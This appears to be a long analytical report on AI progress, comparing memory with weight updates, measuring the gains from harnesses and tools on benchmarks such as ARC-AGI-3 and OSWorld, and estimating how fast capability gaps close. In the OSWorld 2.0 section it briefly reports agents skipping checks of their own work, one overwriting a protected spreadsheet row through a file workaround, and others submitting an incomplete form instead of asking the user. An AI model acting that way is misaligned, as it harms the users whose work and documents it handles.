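Compression and poor selection are two reasons dedicated memory can disappoint. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites work by Zahn and Chana, who found that a system lost 60% of facts and some of the rules it was supposed to follow when it condensed its context to save space. *Memory as Belief* (2026) compares memory methods on five benchmarks and reports that some did worse than no memory, possibly because they retrieved memories that looked related but were of little use.

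None of these comparisons includes changing the model's weights, the alternative that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 paper, using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model worked through streams of 21 to 44 tasks, each stream from a single environment, such as one code repository or database. One version kept records of its past successes in its context, another updated its weights by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earned a higher score, and a third did both. The researchers scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

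| Success rate (%) | Code repository | File apps | Simulated laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight updates only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Past successes in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

This is good evidence for the reply. Putting records in the context raised success by 20.6 percentage points, while weight updates alone raised it by 8.2. Combining the two did only slightly better than records alone. Chance may explain some of that small difference, although reinforcement learning also improved the average with each of the other three ways of choosing records. A second kind of weight update, in which the model learns from a version of itself with extra information, helped in some cases and hurt in others. But in the database stream, which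 had about twice as many tasks as the others, weight updates alone did as well as records.

The experiment also showed something close to the brittleness that Hendrycks and colleagues warn of. With past attempts in its context, the model stopped looking up things it already knew, which saved time, but it often stopped checking its work too. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. In another task, the agent had to split an electricity bill equally between its user and three roommates. In the attempt that the paper shows, it correctly read the bill as $119 but requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75, and it submitted without reviewing the requests. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts at this task, compared with all 16 when reinforcement learning also updated the model's weights. The training seems to have restored the habit of checking,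 which suggests that weight updates can improve how a model uses its records even when they add little to the average score.

Records may do less well when the work changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the model's instructions but not its weights, improved finance scores by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. The only method to finish all three subjects at or above its starting level adjusted the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. But GEPA carries forward a single set of instructions, so each new subject can overwrite what was written for the last. A harness that saved the finance instructions in a separate file and loaded them for finance questions might avoid much of the loss.

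The experiments comparing contexts with weight updates used small models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests recent frontier systems, with fixed weights, on 120 professional assignments of five levels each. The agents keep their notes and skills between assignments, and 19 simulated applications provide the connections they need. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the assignments. The next results the paper highlights are for two versions of GPT-5.6, which each passed 33.17% of the levels.

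These scores are not as bad as they look. An agent passes a level only if its work meets every requirement, and each level has about 27. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each requirement would pass only about 44% of levels. An agent that fails a level also fails all later levels in that assignment without attempting them. The pass rate alone also doesn't measure how much the agents' memories helped, since a strong model might pass many levels without any memory.

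The evidence so far suggests that good records can replace weight updates for much of an agent's work in one stable environment, at least over a few dozen tasks. Khoja and Hiscott's claim is about weeks and months, which these experiments barely test. The exam is the longest of them, but its assignments span 89 professional roles, so it resembles a series of short temporary jobs more than a long stay in one. Asawa and colleagues note that longer sequences would cost more to run and be harder to validate. A test that followed an agent through several months in the same job, alongside a new human employee, would come much closer to settling the question.

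## How much do tools add to an unchanged model?

Most of the memory experiments compared one way of keeping records with another. A forecaster also has to compare additions that have little in common, such as a calculator, a web browser and a checker. Test scores are a poor basis for that comparison, since a gain of ten percentage points in mathematics may represent much more progress than the same gain in general knowledge.

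### A common unit

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting every improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so one can ask how much extra compute would have had the same effect as the added technique. The answer is the compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate:

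1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly alone and 55% with a search engine. If a model without search would need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the gain is 5. The method assumes developers use compute efficiently in each case, because a wasteful training run would make the technique look better than it is.

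Davidson and colleagues applied the method to techniques published by 2023. These are some of their results, which are now history:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a model trained to use five tools, including a calculator and a search engine | Above 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
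| WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser | Above 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought, reasoning step by step before answering | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions | Above 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

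Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5, and their one-time cost was usually under 1% of the cost of the original training. The last column shows that some of the cost saved is only postponed, because the user pays for more computation with every answer.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and are more confident in the overall pattern than in any single figure. For example, Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3, a much larger model trained with about 20 times as much compute. Nobody trained a series of models to find how much compute one without tools would need to match Toolformer, so 20 is a lower bound. GPT-3 also came from a different developer, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. The WebGPT figure compares models that learned from more or fewer human demonstrations of browsing, rather than a model with and without a browser.

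The gains are also specific to a domain. Toolformer had a translation tool but showed no significant improvement in translation. For some tasks, the gain can't be calculated. No amount of training compute would let a language model synthesise a chemical without equipment, so step 3 has no answer.

Nobody knows in general how the gains combine. One team trained a model further on carefully cleaned scientific text, which gave a gain above 67 in mathematics and about 5 in a broader set of science tests. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the gain rose to more than 2,000 in mathematics but only to more than 6 in science.

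### From compute to years

If training compute grows at a steady rate, a compute-equivalent gain can be expressed as time:

years = log(gain) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)

If the compute behind leading models grows about fivefold a year, roughly Epoch AI's estimate, a gain of 5 equals one year of growth. Compute would grow 25-fold in two years, so a gain of 20 equals about 1.9 years. By this measure, Toolformer gained at least 1.9 years on factual questions, at least 1.2 years on another group of question-answering tests (where its gain was above 7), and nothing in translation.

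These figures depend on how fast training compute grows. If it grows fourfold a year, a 20-fold gain would be worth 2.2 years. Training methods also improve, and if they made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, the same gain would be worth only 1.1 years.

The conversion describes a head start on one test. That head start doesn't make later progress faster, and it lasts only as long as the tool helps new models as much as it helped the old one.

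### One model in two harnesses

Experiments from 2026 can directly show the effect of changing a model's surroundings while keeping the model the same. One of the largest effects came from a harness that stopped discarding the model's own reasoning and added no new tools.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The company found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

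OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which summarises long records instead of cutting them. Sol also produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI ran this test itself and benefits from a higher score. But ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra under both conditions on games it keeps largely private. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

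| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter, come from different effort settings, but the adapter scored far higher and cost less at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra in the adapter with reasoning turned off beat Astra in the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

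TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's came from the adapter. Of the 92.1-point gap, 54.9 points separate the two models when both use the Standard harness, and the other 37.2 separate Astra's best scores in the two harnesses. The shares attributed to the model and the harness depend on which is changed first, and would probably be different if Sol had been moved to the adapter first.

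ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal conditions, and because it thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them that way. Both harnesses are useful, because the Standard harness tests whether a model can identify what it will need to remember, while the adapter is closer to the system a customer can buy. The adapter also seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who remembered their plans between moves.

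Harness developers now report similar results for other models. Strands Agents says that, with its open-source harness, Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's test of Astra.

Changing one instruction can also help, though much less. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) encouraged an agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple script then told it to continue and reminded it of the goal, without giving advice about the game. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Scores in a set of mazes also rose in most comparisons, while results on command-line tasks were mixed.

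A harness designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 did better still. To find out why, Rodionov had the script, instead of the model, decide when to restart a lost game. The model's instructions already included the rule for this, but the change still recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialised harness's advantage, so the model evidently hadn't been applying the rule reliably. The improved agents also used more computation, and the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from that.

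### With and without tools

Developers often report scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. According to a web summary of Anthropic's results, titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% alone and 64.7% with web search, code execution and compaction. The tools reduced its error rate from 43.2% to 35.3%, or by 18%.

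According to LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which uses the developer's own figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 rose from 42.7% without tools to 60.0% with them, removing 30% of its errors. The weaker model gained more, but two models from different developers can't establish a pattern, especially since DeepSeek doesn't describe its tools in detail.

Search can also let a model find an exam's answers instead of working them out, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the questions and had another model review the transcripts for leaked answers. Even with the tools, Mythos Preview missed more than a third of the questions, so the tools did not remove the cause of most of its errors.

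Repairs to a harness can also look like progress in the model. OSWorld-Verified tests whether an agent can edit documents, browse the web and manage files on a real computer. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists 78.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 83.4% for its successor, Opus 4.8, an apparent improvement of 5.4 points. But Anthropic had fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on the screen and raised the limit on how much the model could write in each turn. Vellum, a software company that cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, gives Opus 4.7 a revised score of 82.8% after these changes, which reduces the new model's lead to 0.6 points.

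Mythos Preview gained even more from a revised harness, rising from 79.6% to 85.4% according to Steel.dev, another site that compiles results. All these figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and they don't show how much of the gain came from the bug fix and how much from the higher limit.

### When a different harness changes little

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, found almost no effect when it changed harnesses. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a system completes half the time. METR usually runs models in one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. In ReAct, the model simply makes one tool call after another. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step, rates them and carries out the best one.

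Critics suspected that these harnesses made models look weaker than they are in commercial products, which developers tune for their own models. METR (2026) therefore compared ReAct with Anthropic's Claude Code, using Opus 4.5, and Triframe with OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5. It recalculated the time horizons from many random resamples of the results. Claude Code produced a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex produced a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%, but neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

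The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers expect a person to be watching. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, even though no user was present. The measurements are also imprecise enough that a moderate benefit from a better harness could easily have gone unnoticed. METR's January 2026 estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729.

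METR looked for harness effects again when it replaced its testing software, which also changed how the agents ran. It tested five models on the same tasks with the old and new setups. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old setup. o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with the old setup and 78 with the new one. The other three models, including the newest two, showed no significant difference.

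The largest of these comparisons also found a small effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the remaining variation was between runs. The harness had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness, with a 96.0% success rate, and 2.6 million in another, with a 97.5% success rate.

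Two features of this test limit how far the result extends. The models solved 84% to 98% of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help. All three harnesses also let the model run commands on a computer, which is already a very powerful tool, so the comparison shows only what other tools add to it. Inkling, the weakest model, was also the most sensitive to the choice of harness, with a 7.5-point difference between its best and worst.

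Other comparisons show much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness built for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study by Starace in which the choice among three harnesses changed a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

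These results are compatible with METR's if most of the benefit comes from getting the essentials right. Removing something the model needs can greatly reduce performance, while two adequate harnesses may perform about equally well. For example, *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) tested an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, on estimating the physical properties of batteries. The average error was 3.33% with the full harness and 32.94% without the record of earlier attempts. A model less than a quarter of the size had an error of 30.08% with the full harness. Removing the record therefore increased the error about as much as switching to the much smaller model, though the test had only eight cases.

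Extra features can also lower an agent's performance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists a case at Vercel, a software company, in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its tools were cut from 15 to two. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Opus 4.5 extracted information by looking at images 3% of the time in Claude Code and 62% of the time in a harness called CORE-Agent. Much of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy comes from failures of fallback methods like this one. The paper concludes that the effects of model and harness cannot be cleanly separated, because the harness limits the available approaches and the model determines how well they work.

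### Do better models need less help?

If developers train models to do what harnesses used to do for them, the benefit of a harness should shrink over time. Some evidence from programming supports this. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, both from 2025, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%.

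Part of this narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%. But the share of errors that the best harness removed also fell, from 30% to 16%. The comparison is rough because the later range covers fewer harnesses and mixes two models.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found a similar pattern across 72 runs in which strong models built harnesses for weaker ones. The harnesses helped most when the weaker model made many correctable errors, and the best of them fixed about 83% of its mistakes. Harnesses that relied more on fixed rules and ordinary code to produce answers tended to do better. More capable models had less to correct, and a harness was more likely to disturb something that already worked.

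Step-by-step reasoning is another example. Davidson and colleagues found that prompting for it helped more recent models less, although in the original experiments it had usually helped larger models more.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't fit this pattern. Astra is much stronger than Sol, but retaining its reasoning added 35.9 points at maximum effort, compared with 25 points for Sol. The tests used different sets of games, so the exact difference means little, but the benefit clearly did not disappear with the stronger model. One likely reason is that OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. In that case, the model and the harness develop together, and a better model may depend on the right harness as much as a weaker one does.

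A model may also be unable to learn some of what a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers a harness that calls a model repeatedly and backtracks when an attempt goes wrong. The researchers trained a second model of the same size to imitate the first model and harness together. They also proved that, in one theoretical setting and under standard assumptions about computation, such a model cannot learn to do the harness's work by itself. The proof doesn't show how often real tasks resemble that setting.

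How much of a harness's work a model can learn to do itself probably depends on which kind of gap the harness covers. Training can teach a model to plan, check its work or try again after a failure, but it cannot give the model access it lacks. The gains from better instructions and loops may therefore shrink while the gains from access remain.

### Adding the gains to a forecast

A forecaster who adds the benefit of tools to a trend in AI progress may count that benefit twice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes obvious problems before the main test. METR's trend therefore describes the system layer and already includes whatever harnesses have contributed.

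Suppose such a trend implies that a gap will close in three years, and someone announces a tool worth 1.9 years of progress. If similar tools have appeared regularly, the three-year forecast already includes gains from future tools, so it would be wrong to subtract 1.9 and predict 1.1 years. The forecast should move earlier only if the new tool improves on the usual pace.

A forecaster who starts from a trend for models without tools can add the tool's benefit, but needs to know how much the tool will help future models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, closing a gap that is three years away requires 125 times today's compute. A tool whose benefit stays equal to a 20-fold increase in training compute reduces this to 6.25 times, which takes 1.1 years. If the benefit falls to fivefold because newer models need less help, the requirement is 25 times, which takes two years.

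Multiplying the gains of several tools is even riskier. If two tools with a gain of 20 each had independent benefits, their combined gain would be 400, more than the 125 required, so the gap should already be closed. If both tools fix the same errors, the combined gain might be little more than 20. Running today's model with both tools would show which estimate is closer.

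## How fast have past gaps closed, and what closed them?

We can also estimate how long a gap will last by looking at gaps that have already closed. The best-documented example is using an ordinary computer with a screen, mouse and keyboard, which researchers have tracked since 2024 with versions of one public test.

### Two-minute computer tasks

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks, drawn mostly from forums, tutorials and the researchers' own experience. Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset after every attempt. A script prepares the machine, for instance by opening a presentation. The agent then gets an instruction, such as to duplicate the last two slides (an example from Epoch AI's review of the test). It operates the computer one action at a time until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out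 of steps. Thirty of the tasks are in fact impossible. Another script checks only the final state of the computer, such as the edited file.

The human testers were computer science students who had not used the software before. They solved 72.36% of the tasks, and the median task took them 112 seconds. The best AI system, GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen, solved 12.24%. The AI agents often clicked in the wrong place, repeated the same actions or got stuck when an unexpected window opened.

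In March 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 75.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2. By that measure, AI matched the students about 23 months after the test was published in April 2024. Other definitions of parity give slightly different times. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official verified results, lists a 72.6% score from December 2025, after 20 months, but that system made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. The first verified score above the human level from a model working alone came in April 2026, after 24 months. By August, the best verified scores were 90.2% for a system with a specialised harness and 86.0% for a model alone, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

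The human score comes from students tested in 2024, before the tasks were revised. A major upgrade in July 2025 fixed examples that users had reported as faulty, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the test's official website. Epoch AI found that this release changed most of the instructions and that later updates changed another 10%. OpenAI still compares its models with the 2024 human score. People might do better on the repaired tasks, in which case AI reached parity somewhat later than these dates suggest.

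Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which makes scores near the top hard to interpret. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 85.0% in the company's own tests, slightly less than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, but did better on several other benchmarks. This benchmark may therefore be unable to measure much further improvement.

### The harness arrived a few months early

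The best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.8% in 2024. Fable 5 scored 86.0%, also without a text description of the screen or a separate channel for running code. Every system had a mouse and keyboard from the start, so those tools can't explain the improvement, most of which seems to have come from training.

Part of that increase came from a higher limit on the number of steps. Xie and colleagues allowed 15, while most recent results allow up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Going by these figures, about 37 points of the improvement from 5.8% to 62.9% came under the original limit and 20 came from the extra steps. The split is rough because the tasks also changed and a weaker model gains less from extra steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 8.5 points from the same increase in steps.

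Giving a model a better view of the screen also helped, though not always. In 2024, adding the text description to the screenshots raised GPT-4V from 5.26% to 12.17% but lowered one of Google's models from 5.80% to 3.48%. In 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 64.7% to 74.0% when OpenAI stopped shrinking its screenshots. That change accounts for 9.3 points of the 27.7-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, if one adds up the changes in the order OpenAI reported them.

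Specialised harnesses had an even larger effect on some models. In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and between 51% and 56% in three different harnesses. But new models soon overtook such combinations without any help. Yutori's list shows how long each leading harness kept its advantage:

| Best verified score with a harness | Date | First higher score from a model alone | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
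| 60.8% | August 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| 69.9% | October 2025 | March 2026 | 5 months |
| 72.6% | December 2025 | April 2026 | 4 months |
| 83.6% | May 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months |

These are the dates of the verified results, so each head start could be off by some weeks. They suggest that anyone could have reached a given level of performance on these tasks a few months early by building a harness. Harnesses also still helped newer models. One raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.1% to 81.5%, removing 34% of its errors. The best harness for o3 had removed 43% of that model's errors.

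Some of the improvement may have little to do with operating a screen. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A model that is good at programming can therefore fill a spreadsheet's blank cells without using the spreadsheet program and still get full credit on the test.

### The gap reopens on longer work

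In June 2026, about three months after GPT-5.4 outscored the students, XLANG Lab released a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and recovering the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can change the task while the agent is working, and the evidence contains an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about.

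Scripts check an average of 27 points per task, which produces two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the test, defines them for N tasks, where sᵢ is the share of the available credit that the agent earns on task i:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) ÷ N

An agent that did 90% of every task would have a partial score of 90% but a completion rate of zero. The best system in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned an average of 43% of the credit on the tasks it failed to complete. The same model scored above 83% on the older test.

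Agents could usually click and write code well enough, but they failed mostly by losing track of the task. In one workflow, colleagues change the rules for a purchase order by chat message while the agent is working on it. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly, a workaround that had worked well on short tasks, but this time it overwrote a protected row and broke the document. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one colleague's approval. In a visa application with missing financial evidence, weaker agents submitted the incomplete form instead of asking the user.

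Other failures came from timing and specialist knowledge. On a booking site, an agent tried to close a moving pop-up by clicking where its screenshot showed the close button, but the button had already moved. In an engineering program, agents built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong dimensions. Agents also forgot details they had read hundreds of steps earlier, and spent less than 7% of their activity recovering from or repairing mistakes. Longer tasks gave them more opportunities to fail. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed a task that takes people more than 163 minutes.

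Some of these shortfalls depend on the harness. When Opus 4.7 could make several tool calls in one step, its full completion rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. The step limit also matters. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows that when Opus 4.7 made one call per step, increasing the limit from 150 to 500 steps raised its partial score from 20.3% to 49.1%. With the same increase, GPT-5.5, which already combined its calls, improved only from 46.7% to 49.5%.

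Scores have risen quickly since June, but by how much is unclear:

| System | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's developers, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
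| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

*OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, lists two different results for Opus 5 at the same setting. The page doesn't explain the difference, but Steel.dev identifies the lower result as Snorkel AI's own independent run. Anthropic's figures, reported by Vellum, come from the August version of the test. According to Steel.dev, that version changed the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. Full completion has therefore risen by between 11 and 24 points since June, though some of the larger figure may reflect the revised test.

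OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev notes that these scores come from a subset of tasks that can run offline, which *RSIAgent* puts at 82 of the 108. Astra's 72.6% doesn't show that AI has matched people on long tasks too, because it is a partial score, while the students' 72.36% counts finished tasks.

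Other developers are catching up with the early leaders faster than anyone is approaching completion of every task. *Qwen-CUA* (August 2026) presents models trained specifically to operate computers. The larger one completed 21.2% of the tasks and had a partial score of 53.3%, almost exactly matching Opus 4.8's results from June.

### Arithmetic, where a tool did most of the work

Early language models were noticeably bad at exact arithmetic. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. The obvious fix was to let models run code.

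*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Codex answered school word problems either by reasoning in words or by writing a short Python program that calculated the answer. With ordinary numbers, it got about 66% right in words and 72% with programs. On versions of the problems with much larger numbers, its accuracy fell below 25% in words but only to about 61% with programs.

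Few cases isolate the tool's effect this well, because the same model answered the same problems with and without it. Most of the remaining errors must have come from writing the wrong program, so the tool closed the gap in calculation but not in understanding the question.

OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users code execution in July 2023, about three years after GPT-3. Python existed long before GPT-3, but developers first had to train a model that could reliably turn a question into a working program. They could then add the tool quickly, and users no longer had to rely on the model to do long multiplication itself.

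### Visual puzzles, where the model did

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, shows the opposite pattern. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A search engine doesn't help because the rule is new. Scores rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in the 14 months from May 2025 to July 2026.

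The average person in ARC Prize's tests solved about 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% in December 2025, so models passed the average person within the next seven months.

Poetiq, a small AI company, produced one of the larger jumps with a harness that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, criticise them and try again. The harness raised the score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost per puzzle. GPT-5.2 reached almost the same score in the same month without the harness. The harness's head start was even shorter than the one on OSWorld, which supports the view that most of the lasting improvement came from the models.

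The scores alone can't show how much of the gain came from longer reasoning, better general training or practice on similar puzzles. Newer models reason for longer before they answer, which uses more computation per puzzle, but they can use the extra time well only because developers trained them to. ARC Prize also publishes practice puzzles, and developers can create many more like them.

### From three cases to a base rate

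These three cases are included because they closed, so their average time is not a reliable estimate for the next gap. Suppose someone had listed 20 gaps in 2024 and three of them closed within two years, after an average of 18 months. A reader who looked only at those three might conclude that gaps close in 18 months, even though only 15% of the gaps on the list closed within two years.

A proper base rate needs a list that includes gaps that stayed open, and preferably one whose items were not chosen because they were nearly solved. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues scored come fairly close, since they took the list from psychology. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got full marks on none of the ten, and GPT-5, released 29 months later, got full marks on two. These gaps closed much more slowly than those in the computer tasks or the puzzles. However, ten items are a very small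 sample, the abilities are broader than most tests, and newer models may have closed more of the gaps.

Counting from a test's publication also makes gaps seem to close faster than they did. Researchers tend to publish a test when AI systems are just becoming able to attempt it, so the count leaves out the years before anyone thought the gap worth measuring. The first ARC puzzles appeared in 2019, and language models failed at them for about five years. Models mastered the next set in little more than a year because it came out at the same time as models trained to reason at length. ARC Prize then reopened the gap with ARC-AGI-3, much as XLANG Lab did with its longer tasks.

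Publishing a test also draws developers' attention to the gap it measures. Developers include OSWorld scores in their launch announcements, and companies sell them practice environments for this kind of work. There is no public leaderboard for managing grants at Georgetown University. A gap with no automatic grader and little commercial value will probably get less attention and close more slowly, if it closes at all.

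If a gap has a public test, automatic grading and several developers competing on it, a reasonable first guess is that AI will match an average person on short tasks in one to two years. Evidence from OSWorld suggests that a good harness might shorten that by two to five months. The guess does not cover the longer jobs that these tasks are part of. Five months after the release of OSWorld 2.0, the highest-scoring system on Snorkel AI's page still left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

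## What do measured trends say about when a lagging ability catches up?

For short tasks like those in OSWorld, counting from the test's publication gives a rough date for when AI will catch up. For longer work, a forecaster can extend the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when it will reach a given length. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a 50% success rate.

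### Fitting a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 software and research tasks and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The tasks range from picking out a certain type of file by its name, which takes three seconds, to jobs that take many hours. Each AI system attempted each task about eight times.

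Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to each system's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and h is the time horizon. The slope, β, sets how sharply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, p is 50%.

At METR's average slope of about 0.6, a system with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of its horizon. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI systems usually finish much faster than people.

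The researchers then plotted each system's horizon against its release date, on a scale where steady doubling makes a straight line. Horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the systems' horizons together.

### One domain far behind the others

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) uses results from nine existing benchmarks to check whether other kinds of work follow the same trend. Some publish only an overall score, so for those METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. This is less reliable than fitting a curve to individual tasks, especially when the horizon is far from the typical task length.

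In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the leading systems had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

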